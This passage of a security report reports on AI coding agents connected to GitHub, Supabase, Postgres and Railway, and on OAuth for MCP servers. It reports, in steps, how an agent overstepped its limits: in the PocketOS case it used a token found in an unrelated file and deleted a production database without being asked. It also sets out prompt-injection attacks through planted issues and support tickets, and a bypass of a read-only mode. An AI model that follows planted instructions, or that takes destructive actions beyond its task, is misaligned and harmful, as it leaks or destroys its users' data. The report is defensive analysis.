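In 2026, developers of the server were also working on labels that describe where data came from. One change adds a security label to the results of the tool that fetches files, for users who have turned on experimental features (GitHub, 2026). A related proposal for issue searches marks every issue as untrusted and records who may read it. A host could use such labels to stop private text from reaching a public repository, though the labels have no effect if the host ignores them. As GitHub describes the proposal, if a search finds issues in both public and private repositories,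 the whole result is labeled "public", so a host that trusted the label could leak the private issues.

### The dispute over fault

Commentators agree on what happened but disagree about who should have prevented it. Invariant Labs calls the problem a critical vulnerability affecting GitHub's server, but says the server's code has no flaw. It argues that the weakness is in the design of the whole agent system, so GitHub can't fix it alone by changing the server. Invariant recommends giving agents access only to the repositories they need and adding software that monitors their calls and can, for instance, limit an agent to one repository per session. Invariant sells such software, which DevClass notes is not a complete fix.

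The server can't detect who prompted a call, but its settings could still have prevented the leak. Read-only mode blocks the pull request, and lockdown mode, if it covers lists of issues, keeps the planted text from the model. Each mode also removes something that owners want from the agent. GitHub can't stop the attack from the server while letting the agent read outsiders' issues, read private code and write in public in the same conversation.

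In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA emphasizes permissions. It writes that the user gives the GitHub tools "blanket access", which lets them read and write across public and private repositories when they should be limited to particular ones. This is a fair description of classic tokens with the "repo" scope and of sign-in through an OAuth app, but not of fine-grained tokens, which had been available for more than three years when the guidance appeared. The agency also blames malicious or compromised tools for moving private content into public repositories. Invariant's demonstration needed no such tools, so someone who read only the NSA's account might wrongly conclude that installing trusted servers is enough.

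Others hold the user responsible. heise online writes that the attack depends on the user being somewhat reckless, but adds that this is probably not far-fetched, since handing tedious work to an agent is attractive. It also criticises MCP for weak rules on authentication. That criticism may be fair, but stronger authentication wouldn't have stopped this attack.

The user makes the two most important decisions, which token to use and whether to keep reading approval prompts. The choice of token deserves more attention because the user makes it once, with time to think. But GitHub limits the options. It has no classic scope for reading private code without changing it, fine-grained tokens still don't cover some common work, and GitHub's own guide recommends "repo" as a minimum. A careful user could have avoided the May 2025 leak, but someone who followed the standard instructions might well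 not have.

### Whether better-trained models would solve it

Invariant Labs also argues that training models to behave safely is not enough, because Claude 4 Opus, which it calls highly aligned and secure, followed fairly simple planted instructions. It says many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors miss the attack, but does not name them or say how many it tried.

One successful attack shows that this model could be deceived in May 2025. It doesn't show how often, because the researchers don't report how many attempts failed, or how a 2026 model would respond to the same issue. Measuring a success rate would require many runs with varied texts, including some that an attacker revised after earlier ones failed. Neither the press reports on the demonstration nor GitHub's announcement of lockdown mode gives such a rate. GitHub's decision to keep outsiders' text away from the model suggests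 that its developers didn't want to rely on the model to resist deception, but it isn't evidence of how well the model resists.

Invariant also argues that, whichever model is used, training can't anticipate every organisation's security rules. One company may want its agent to copy documentation from a private repository to a public one every week, while at another the same action would be a serious breach. A model that sees only the request and the files may not be able to tell whether the action is allowed.

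This is a good reason to doubt that training can settle every case, but it is weaker for the case Invariant chose. The owner had asked the agent to look at some issues. No reasonable reading of that request includes publishing the owner's salary, and a model could recognise this without being given the organisation's rules. A better-trained model might well refuse the instructions in Invariant's issue and still make mistakes when an attacker's request resembles the owner's normal work.

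Even a high rate of refusal may not protect an owner whose repository is open to the public, since an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a model follows a planted issue once in a hundred attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of a hundred issues succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If the model follows only one in a thousand malicious issues, an attacker who files a hundred still has about a 10% chance that at least one works. These rates are hypothetical, and real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one text will probably refuse a close copy, which lowers the attacker's chance, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise it. Someone might also notice a hundred strange issues and close them before the agent reads them all.

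Better training is still worthwhile because it reduces the number of attacks that succeed and can work in conversations where the agent needs broad access. But it is a poor substitute for a narrow token when the task permits one. If the token covers only the public repository, GitHub refuses every request the agent makes for a private one.

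## The Supabase server and a key that bypasses row-level security

GitHub can block an agent from a whole repository, but a database often needs finer limits because one table may hold the records of thousands of customers. Supabase, a service that hosts databases for apps, relies on row-level security to prevent customers from accessing each other's records. In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated that a customer could bypass this protection by submitting a support ticket, if a developer's coding agent later read the ticket using a privileged account.

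### How row-level security works

Supabase's databases run on Postgres, an open-source database program. In Postgres, a developer can attach rules called policies to a table. Each policy is a condition that a row must meet before a user can read or change it, for instance that the customer number on a ticket matches that of the person who has signed in. The database applies the condition to every query. If a customer asks for all tickets, the database returns only that customer's own, even if the web page's programmer forgot to filter them.

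Many Supabase apps depend on row-level security policies because the page in the customer's browser queries the database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. The key is safe to publish only if the policies are correct.

Some jobs, such as monthly billing, need access to every customer's data. For these, Supabase provides the service role, a database account (Postgres calls accounts "roles") that is exempt from row-level security. Developers are supposed to use its key only in code on their own servers, where customers can't reach it. The exemption is reasonable for a billing program, which does the same thing every month whatever customers write in their tickets, but riskier for an agent, whose next action can depend on what it has just read.

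### A support ticket that reached a private table

General Analysis modelled a company's support desk. Customers filed tickets through a web app, support staff answered them, and developers worked in the code editor Cursor, whose agent could query the database through Supabase's MCP server. According to Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the database had row-level security and the MCP server used its default settings. The database held the tickets and a private table called "integration_tokens". If that table contained keys for other services, as its name suggests, a leak would expose more than this database.

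Willison quotes the main passages of General Analysis's post. The attack took five steps:

1. The attacker, who was a customer, filed a ticket with instructions addressed to the coding agent. They told it to read the private table and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. The ticket waited in the queue with all the others.
3. A developer asked Cursor's agent to list the latest support tickets.
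4. The agent fetched the tickets with the service role, came to the planted instructions and followed them. It read the private table and wrote the contents into the ticket's thread.
5. The attacker opened the ticket and read the tokens.

As in the GitHub case, one server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data (the tokens), text from an outsider (the ticket) and a way to send that data out (the thread).

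GitHub's server has separate tools for reading and publishing, so a user can leave out the ones that publish. Supabase's server has a tool that runs any query in SQL, the language for reading and changing databases. That tool can fetch the ticket, read the tokens and write them into the thread, so a user who wants the agent to query tickets can't prevent it from writing by leaving out a tool.

The leak was also less visible than the one on GitHub, where a stranger might have noticed it and warned the owner. Normally, only the customer, who in this case was the attacker, and the support staff would see a message in a support thread.

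### Where the ticket gained the developer's rights

*Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks*, a tutorial from the AI developer tools company Weights & Biases, describes what each party in the scenario could see. The table adds whose instructions each party acts on.

| Party | What it could read | Whose instructions it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The customer's own tickets | The customer's own |
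| Support worker | Tickets assigned to that worker or the worker's team | The employer's |
| Developer | The whole database, through the agent | The developer's own and the employer's |
| Developer's coding agent | The whole database | The developer's, and possibly those in any text it reads |

Once the customer's text entered the model's context in step 4, the agent could act on it with the developer's rights. Until then, the text was a harmless row in a table. A support worker could have opened the ticket without putting the tokens at risk, because the database would have rejected that worker's requests for the private table. The agent had both the text and a connection that could read that table.

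No permission check failed. The attacker, as a customer, was allowed to file a ticket, the service role was allowed to read every table and add messages, and the attacker was allowed to read the ticket's thread. Row-level security let the attacker read the tokens because they were now part of the attacker's own ticket.

General Analysis and Supabase appear to disagree about whether the attack bypassed row-level security. General Analysis writes that the service role bypasses it. Supabase denies that MCP does so and says the protections remain fully enforced, but it concedes that a server may run with higher privileges and that this one did. Both are right about the mechanism. The database applied its rules correctly, but the rules exempted the account that the agent was using, so they did not protect customers' data from the attack.

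The developer had asked only for a list of tickets. An agent using an account that could read the ticket tables and nothing else could have produced that list, and the planted instructions would have returned an error message instead of the tokens. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* recommends this kind of credential, with permission only to read tables that aren't sensitive. It also recommends placing a gateway between the model and the database to check each action. Pomerium sells access-control software of that kind, but restricting the credential doesn't require buying a gateway.

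Supabase also offers a way to keep row-level security policies in force. Its code repository includes a second MCP server, which connects an app's own users through the same interface the app uses. If the policies are correct, an agent connected through this server as a support worker should be able to see only what the worker can see.

### Supabase's reply

In Supabase's first public response, in July 2025, an engineer who worked on the MCP server complained in an online discussion that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's procedure for reporting security problems and had not answered its messages. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, General Analysis denied Supabase the chance to warn users and add protections before publication, which is the usual reason for reporting a flaw privately. The complaint has no bearing on whether the attack works, and a private report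 could not have led to a complete fix, because the weakness lies in how a model treats the text it reads.

In its September post, the company said that nobody had reported a Supabase customer losing data through MCP, and that any database connected to an agent without further safeguards carries the same risk. It did not repeat the complaint. The post's author first wanted to dispute General Analysis's set-up, then accepted that it was realistic. Many people who build apps mainly by prompting a model work alone, with no security team or separate test database, and connect the agent to their live database.

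Supabase recommends several measures, which would have affected the demonstrated attack in very different ways.

**Read-only mode** would have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because the agent could not have written the tokens into the thread. In this mode, the server runs SQL through a database account without write permission and also disables the other tools that make changes, according to its Supabase repository. A tool from another server could still have sent the tokens out, as with a read-only GitHub token. Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in this mode.

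In July 2025, Supabase's documentation recommended read-only mode to prevent unintended changes to the database. Willison urged the company to warn explicitly about data theft too. The current documentation does, using an example almost identical to General Analysis's attack. But the sample configuration Willison quoted had read-only mode on and limited access to one project, while the ready-made command on Supabase's current setup page includes neither setting unless the reader selects it.

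**Limiting the server to one project** would have made no difference, since the tickets and the tokens were in the same project. It is still worth doing because, without that limit, the agent can reach every project the user has granted it access to. A planted ticket in a small test app could then lead the agent to query a different app's customer database.

**Marking query results as untrusted** might have stopped the attack. The server now wraps each query's results in a warning to the model not to follow instructions in the data. The engineer reported in July 2025 that the published attacks no longer worked after this change, even against Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and by then fairly old model. This result is useful evidence only about those attacks, since an attacker who knows about the warning can write new ones, and Supabase gives no success rate for them. The company also tried using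 a separate model to detect dangerous content. By September, Supabase had concluded that these methods reduced the risk without eliminating it, and it listed them under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong".

Manual approval would have stopped the attack if the developer had read each call, because a request about tickets gave the agent no reason to open a table of tokens. But users tire of approval prompts, and Supabase warns that an attacker can hide the important words of a call off the edge of the screen.

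A newer safeguard requires the user to confirm SQL that the server recognises as destructive. It probably wouldn't have helped here, because reading a table and adding a message aren't destructive. Supabase warns that the check may miss some destructive operations, and that some host applications can be set to answer the confirmation automatically.

**Choosing groups of tools** could have removed the SQL tool, but then the agent could not have used it to list the tickets. The server also has a group for notebooks, which are saved documents containing queries. If that group is on, the agent can run SQL from a notebook even when the user has switched the database group off.

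### Keeping the agent away from live data

Supabase's strongest advice in September 2025 was never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the data of an app's real customers. Following it would have prevented the attack, because a development database has no tickets from strangers and, if the developer fills it with invented or disguised records, no secrets worth stealing. The precaution fails if someone copies the production database into the development one without removing the sensitive data.

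The developer in the demonstration wanted to see the latest support tickets, which exist only in the live database, so a rule against production data would block the task along with the attack. The rule is acceptable for someone who uses the agent to design tables and try out code, but less so for someone who needs to find out why a customer's order failed last night.

The documentation has since changed to accommodate that second user. An earlier Supabase guide told developers not to connect the server to production and said it was designed only for development and testing. The newer guide allows a connection when a task requires evidence from production. It asks the developer to limit the server to one project, use read-only mode, enable only the necessary groups of tools and write the narrowest query that can answer the question. It also says that monitoring routines that run with nobody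 present to approve calls should have only pre-approved, read-only tools, and should recommend changes instead of making them.

The new advice is probably more likely to be followed, but it lacks the old rule's complete protection. An agent investigating production problems will read text from customers, and the read-only account doesn't by itself hide the private tables, so two parts of the lethal trifecta remain.

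For companies that run the model themselves, the September post suggests CaMeL, a design that uses two models. One reads untrusted text but can't control any tools, while the other controls the tools without reading that text. A developer using an ordinary coding agent can't rebuild it this way.

### Read-only in the server or in the database

A server can offer a read-only mode by connecting to the database with an account that has no write permission, as Supabase's does, or by connecting with a more powerful account and trying to block changes in its own code. An early Postgres server from Anthropic took the second approach, and researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found a way to bypass the block.

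Anthropic had published the server as a reference implementation, an example for other developers to use and learn from. It let an agent look up the structure of a database and run queries that were supposed to be unable to change anything. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how this restriction was meant to work. The server started a read-only transaction before passing on each query and ended it after the query had run. A transaction is a series of operations that the database treats as a unit, and in a read-only one, Postgres rejects every change until the transaction ends.

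The read-only transaction blocked a single instruction to delete every table. But the server accepted several instructions in one request, and one of them could end the transaction early. Any instructions after that ran with the full permissions of the database account. In their test, the researchers used this to delete all the tables through a server that was supposed to be read-only.

The server had sent its restriction over the same connection as the agent's text, so the text could cancel the restriction by ending the transaction. Ending a transaction doesn't change an account's permissions, so if the server had used a database account without write permission, the database would have refused the deletion wherever it appeared in the request. Datadog Security Labs recommends using such an account in any case.

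They also identify one problem that it would not have solved. The server reused database connections, so a request could change a connection's settings for whoever used it next. The researchers set a time limit of one millisecond, and any query on that connection that took longer failed. An attacker could disrupt other people's work this way but could not alter their data. The developers eventually fixed both weaknesses by accepting only one instruction per request and closing the connection after each call.

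The fix was slow to reach users. Someone reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release, and Datadog reported it independently the following April, along with a fix. The software company Zed Industries fixed its own version within days. Anthropic corrected the source code at the end of May 2025 and retired the server the same day, but the downloadable version still had the flaw. In August, that version still had about 21,000 downloads a week, though the number of people affected was probably much lower because automated systems often download a package repeatedly. Anyone who had set up a restricted account was protected from the deletion without installing a new version.

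Other database servers have had similar flaws. *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in OSV's public list of software flaws, describes a server that checked only whether a request began with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data, so a request could begin that way and continue with something else. The security company Akamai found the same check in a server for the Apache Pinot database. Outsiders who could reach that server over the internet without signing in could query any table, and Akamai warns that they might take over the whole database.

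AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, released a fix for a flaw in its own Postgres server, but named a database account with minimal permissions as the strongest control, because the database enforces those permissions whatever SQL it receives. It also warns against connecting as an administrator, since administrator accounts bypass row-level security, as Supabase's service role does.

Even a restricted account may be able to change or leak data. Postgres lets developers store small programs, called functions, inside the database, and some of these run with the permissions of the person who created them. If a read-only account is allowed to call such a function, it can change data indirectly. A read-only account may also be able to read everything, so a developer who wants to prevent leaks has to restrict which tables and rows it can read.

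Supabase's read-only mode is much harder to bypass than the one Datadog studied, because the database rejects changes. But like GitHub's read-only mode, it doesn't reduce the permissions of the underlying login. The developer turns on Supabase's mode with a setting in the server's web address, which is usually stored in a configuration file, so a coding agent that can edit the file might remove the setting.

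Limiting the token itself would close that gap. In September 2025, Supabase was planning access tokens with narrower permissions. Its guide now tells developers who create a token for an automated system to limit it to one project and to the permissions its tools need. But the guide still requires full write access for OAuth applications that developers register themselves for use with the server.

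## The PocketOS deletion and a token that allowed too much

A coding agent can destroy data without an attacker or planted text to mislead it. On Friday 24 April 2026, one deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent found a token in a file and used it to send a request directly to Railway, the company that hosted the database, without going through an MCP tool.

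### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on the social network X the next day. PocketOS was using the code editor Cursor, whose agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It came across a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that Railway provides for a database. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

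One request was enough. The volume contained the production database, and its backups disappeared along with it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

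On Sunday, Crane announced that the data had been recovered. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), quotes both sides confirming this. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. It is unclear why the recovery took two days, since Crane wrote in his post that he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes, and he quoted a reply. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The lasting harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and manual work, and articles based only on Crane's first post overstate the loss.

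Some of those articles also give the wrong date for the deletion, which happened on Friday, 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday, 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, also gives 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) puts the deletion on "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and the same article places the deletion one day after an announcement made on 23 April.

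### How the agent got around any list of tools

In February 2026, Railway said its local MCP server was experimental and omitted destructive actions by design. An agent restricted to that server's tools could not have deleted the volume. But even if PocketOS had installed the server, the agent could have sent the same request with the token from the file. Of the three limits in the reach framework, only the token's own would have applied.

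Many of the defences in the GitHub and Supabase cases would not have helped here. Lockdown mode and warnings around query results protect against text from outsiders, and by Crane's account no such text was involved. A token with narrower permissions would have helped, because it limits the damage from mistakes as well as attacks.

The PocketOS deletion is one of several reported accidents of this kind. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, according to a collection of such cases from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

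### What the token was for and what it permitted

Crane says PocketOS created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach its services. Railway hasn't confirmed that purpose, but its statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to the whole account, the maximum possible. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) adds that the token was long-lived.

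| | What the job needed | What the token permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Adding and removing domains | Anything the account's owner could do through Railway's programming interface, including deleting volumes |
| Place | The services whose domains PocketOS managed | Every workspace and project in the account, in both staging and production |
| Time | As long as it takes to change a domain | An extended period |

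Crane writes that when he created the token, nothing warned him how much access it gave, and that he would never have stored it had he known. Abdelwahab largely concedes that the warning was missing. He writes that the right kind of token existed, but the process didn't make clear which one to choose, and the easiest path produced one with more access than the work required.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about what other kinds of token were available. Crane claims that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", with an administrator's full powers. Abdelwahab lists three types that a customer can create: one for the account, one for a single workspace, and one for a single project and environment. Railway also supports OAuth for other companies' apps.

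Crane is wrong about environments but seems to be right about operations. Railway's *Public API* documentation distinguishes the three token types by where they work and lists no way to restrict what they do there. In the forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, which began months before the deletion, mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token. One reply said that tokens inherit the access of the user who creates them, so a customer could add a second user with a lesser role. This might have worked for PocketOS if such a role could manage domains, but few people would think of it when they only wanted to change a web address.

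The "right" token Abdelwahab has in mind might not have prevented the deletion. Customers use the production services, so a token for managing their domains would probably have been a project token for production. As far as the documentation shows, that token could also have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that permitted only domain changes. Other hosting companies offer something close to this. Two years before the deletion, DigitalOcean (2024) introduced tokens that permit only chosen actions, such as updating a firewall.

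### The limits that were missing

Crane names several limits, some of which would have stopped the deletion, while others would only have reduced the damage.

| Limit | Would it have prevented the deletion? | Would it have reduced the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| A token for domain operations only | Yes | Not needed |
| A token for one environment only | Yes for a staging token, probably not for a production one | No, if the token was for production |
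| Confirmation by a person | Yes, if the person recognised the volume | No, if the person approved without checking |
| Delayed deletion | No | Yes, if someone noticed in time |
| Backups stored separately | No | Yes, except for data newer than the last backup |

Confirmation has to come from outside the agent's control. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name, or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name fails his own requirement that an agent must not be able to complete the step, because an agent could look up the name and type it. A message to the owner's phone would be much harder to get around. It would also interrupt scripts that legitimately delete volumes with nobody present, such as after an automated test, so a provider might require phone approval only for production data.

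Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply apparently from Railway's staff explains that the interface had a separate operation without the delay. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty of time to reverse the deletion. PocketOS might still have been offline until he did, but it wouldn't have needed the old backup.

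Backups protect against deletion only if the credential that can delete the data can't also delete the backups. Railway warned in its documentation before the incident that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane says the warning was buried and that such copies aren't real backups. These copies still help if a faulty update damages a table, but not if someone deletes the whole volume. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes volume backups that the company stores independently of the volume, so a customer can restore from them after losing it.

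Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion only made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable. Neither he nor Cooper specifies which copy Railway used for the recovery, but the data survived because the agent's request did not destroy every copy. Crane didn't know that on Saturday and could not start the recovery himself, so the remaining copies didn't help his customers that day.

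Of these limits, the narrow token interferes least with this job, because changing domains never requires deleting storage. It wouldn't help if the agent's job included deleting old test volumes, because the token would have to permit deletion. For that agent, a token confined to staging would protect production, and a delay would protect against deleting the wrong staging volume.

### What rests on Crane's word

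Railway could see the token, the request and the volume in its own systems. It presumably learned from Crane that an agent had sent the request, because Abdelwahab says Railway handled it exactly as it would have handled one from a script. Crane's account is the only source for the routine task, the credential mismatch, the agent's search for a token and the lack of any instruction to delete something. Railway accepts these details and nothing published contradicts them, but neither Crane nor Railway has published a log of the agent's session.

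Crane published the agent's written explanation, which he requested after the deletion and calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. News reports widely quoted the explanation.

The agent's confession is poor evidence of why it acted. A language model asked to explain its actions produces plausible text from the conversation so far, which by then included an angry user and a deleted database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that models generate text from patterns without truly understanding consequences, and that earlier studies found agents flattering or appeasing their users. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* makes a similar point about the underlying models' obsequiousness.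 The explanation about staging fits what happened and may be correct, but the model could have written the same sentence if the cause had been something else.

In its explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requests them. Crane says this matches Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. As quoted, the rule covers Git commands, and deleting a volume isn't one, so the agent may have broken the spirit of the rule rather than its wording. Written rules for agents generally have this weakness, because no one can list every dangerous action in advance.

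### Who was responsible

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and leaves the model's share of the blame for a later article. He points out that Cursor advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy a production environment. He adds that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to keep the agent from making changes until the user approves. He argues that instructions to a model are only advice, so the real limits have to be in the token and in the service that receives the request.

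The incident supports that argument, but his case against Cursor is incomplete. He doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, or whether the advertised guardrails were on. Cursor's protection failed if it was supposed to ask and didn't, but PocketOS shares the responsibility if it had turned the prompts off. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

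Railway accepts some of the blame. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions and used an outdated part of the interface that lacked the delay. His statement emphasizes the responsibility of the agent and the customer. Abdelwahab says more about Railway's responsibility, including the confusing choice of tokens and the deletion that nobody could undo.

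Others criticise Crane. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, asks in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* why anyone gave an AI agent production credentials without a safeguard. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the incident partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. A Railway customer in sungkhum's thread writes that others should be fine as long as they don't leave such a key "in a random file".

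The critics are right that the deletion depended on a token PocketOS had left where the agent could read it. But by Crane's account, nobody decided to give the agent production access. PocketOS gave it a folder or a computer to work on and forgot, or never knew, how much access one of the files gave. The counts of keys in configuration files suggest that many developers make the same mistake. Crane could have read the documentation on tokens and backups more carefully and kept another copy of his customers' data outside Railway. But only Railway could have offered a token limited to domains, and it had already judged instant deletion too risky for people using its website.

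### What Railway changed

Within a week, Railway had added the 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through its API. It also delayed the deletion of the backups. Railway now emails the owner a link for restoring the volume, according to a reply in meirelon's August 2026 forum thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. The customer in that thread could still see the volume during the 48 hours, so they thought the deletion had failed and kept repeating it.

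The grace period covers a volume the customer deleted but not one they wiped, which empties the volume without removing it, according to a reply in muckenhammer-create's thread *Production Data Loss* (2026). A customer had asked for help there in May 2026 after replacing a database volume by accident. In August, Railway still stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommended exporting the database as protection against losing the volume itself.

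Railway has changed less about its tokens. Abdelwahab promised to make each token type's level of access more obvious, and the current documentation describes the account token as the broadest type. Railway also advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to an administrator's access. But in August 2026, dimau asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, and another customer answered that Railway had none. That customer recommended instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. According to Crane, PocketOS had given its agent a similar rule.

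Anyone who had left an old token in a file remained at risk until October 2026 at the latest, when Railway invalidated every user's tokens after a separate attack on its own systems (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*).

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's remote MCP server instead of using a token from a file. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, and the resulting tokens are short-lived. His claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because by August 2026 the tools included one that removes volumes, according to *Railway MCP*, a directory's copy of Railway's description. The server labels such actions as destructive, but whether anyone has to approve them depends on the host.

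## How a remote server acts for a user through OAuth

The browser sign-in that Railway recommends for agents uses OAuth, so the user doesn't have to paste a key into a file. With a remote server, OAuth often runs twice, once to connect the client to the MCP server and once to connect the MCP server to the service that has the data.

Suppose a company runs a remote MCP server named IssueDesk, which lists and closes GitHub issues, and a developer wants to use it from Visual Studio Code. IssueDesk is fictional, but the steps below follow the July 2026 version of the MCP specification.

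### Connecting the client to IssueDesk

At the start, the client knows only IssueDesk's web address. Under the Model Context Protocol authorization rules, it gets a token in seven steps:

1. The client sends IssueDesk a request without a token. IssueDesk refuses it and points the client to a document that lists its sign-in servers. The client chooses one and fetches that server's own description, which contains the addresses for logging in and for collecting tokens.
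2. The client identifies itself to the sign-in server with a client ID.
3. The client generates a long random secret and computes a second value from it. It opens the login page in the user's browser and sends along the computed value, IssueDesk's address and the scopes it wants.
4. The user logs in and approves the request.
5. The sign-in server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code, a temporary string that the client can exchange for a token. It should also include its issuer, the web address that identifies the sign-in server. The client compares this with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser.
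6. The client sends the code and the original secret to the sign-in server. The server repeats the computation from step 3 and, if the results match, issues an access token, sometimes with a refresh token.
7. The client attaches the access token to every request it sends to IssueDesk.

The secret in step 3 belongs to a method called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which protects the authorization code from theft. In PKCE's terms, the secret is the verifier and the computed value is the challenge:

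challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

SHA-256 is a function that turns any input into a string of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long random input from that string. The code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it, but the client sends the verifier directly to the sign-in server. A thief who has only the code and the challenge therefore can't get a token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use PKCE and to abandon the sign-in if the sign-in server doesn't advertise support for it.

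PKCE proves that the program exchanging the authorization code is the one that started the request, but not that this program is Visual Studio Code or that it is harmless.

The first step is risky because the client fetches addresses supplied by a server it doesn't yet trust. If the client runs in a data centre, a hostile MCP server can send it to an address on the internal network, and some cloud systems provide credentials at such addresses. The Model Context Protocol security guidance advises these clients to block private network addresses and check every redirect.

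### Connecting IssueDesk to GitHub

IssueDesk also needs a GitHub token to close an issue, so it has to be a client of GitHub. The company registers IssueDesk with GitHub once, by hand, and receives a fixed client ID. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* (2026) explains that many MCP servers act both as the sign-in server for the MCP client and as an application registered with the outside service.

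This adds a detour to step 4. IssueDesk redirects the developer's browser to GitHub, where the developer logs in and approves IssueDesk's access. GitHub sends the browser back with a code, which IssueDesk exchanges for a GitHub token and keeps. Only then does IssueDesk create its own code for Visual Studio Code. The secrets end up in different places:

| Party | What it holds after sign-in | Where that works |
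|---|---|---|
| The client in Visual Studio Code | An IssueDesk token for this developer | IssueDesk |
| IssueDesk | A GitHub token for each user who has connected | GitHub |
| The developer's browser | A login cookie for GitHub | GitHub's website |
| The model | No token | Nowhere |

Someone who steals the token from the developer's laptop can do only what IssueDesk's tools allow. The thief might also copy the refresh token. For clients that can't securely store a secret of their own, such as programs installed on a user's computer, the sign-in server must replace the refresh token when the client uses it, so the stolen copy stops working.

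Disconnecting takes two steps as well. If the developer removes IssueDesk from Visual Studio Code, IssueDesk may still store the GitHub token. To be sure its access ends, the developer also has to withdraw the approval in GitHub's settings.

### Why IssueDesk may not forward the client's token

The specification forbids IssueDesk from accepting a GitHub token from the client or forwarding one, although this practice, called token passthrough, would make IssueDesk simpler to build.

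One reason is that a server can't tell who is entitled to use it if it accepts tokens meant for other services. Suppose IssueDesk let in anyone with a valid GitHub token. The developer may have given such a token to an unrelated app, such as one that charts coding activity. The app's owner could present the token to IssueDesk and pass as the developer. The owner could already use the token at GitHub, but IssueDesk may also offer things that GitHub doesn't, such as the company's internal notes on each issue.

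Forwarding the token also makes a break-in harder to investigate, because GitHub's logs may attribute IssueDesk's requests to the client that originally obtained the token. Per-client rate limits can fail for a similar reason if they depend on knowing whom the token was issued for.

To enforce the rule, IssueDesk checks the token's audience, meaning the server it was issued for. This is why the client sends IssueDesk's address in steps 3 and 6. Suppose the sign-in server also issues tokens for the company's wiki server, and an attacker breaks into it and copies the tokens that arrive there. IssueDesk must reject those tokens because their audience is the wiki server.

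The check depends partly on the sign-in server. Clients must send the address even to sign-in servers that don't support this feature, and those servers may issue a token with no audience. IssueDesk then has to confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it.

Neither rule reduces what IssueDesk itself can do at GitHub, because it still has a GitHub token for every user, with whatever permissions that user approved.

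### How an earlier approval can let an attacker in

However many programs connect to IssueDesk, GitHub deals with only one client, IssueDesk itself. GitHub skips the approval page for applications that a user has already approved, and an attacker may be able to exploit this. With IssueDesk as the example, the attack in the Model Context Protocol guidance goes as follows:

1. The developer connects Visual Studio Code to IssueDesk in the normal way and approves IssueDesk at GitHub.
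2. The attacker registers a client of their own with IssueDesk and gives their own website as the address for authorization codes.
3. The attacker sends the developer a link that starts a sign-in for this client.
4. The developer clicks on it. IssueDesk redirects the browser to GitHub, which recognises IssueDesk and sends the browser straight back without asking anything.
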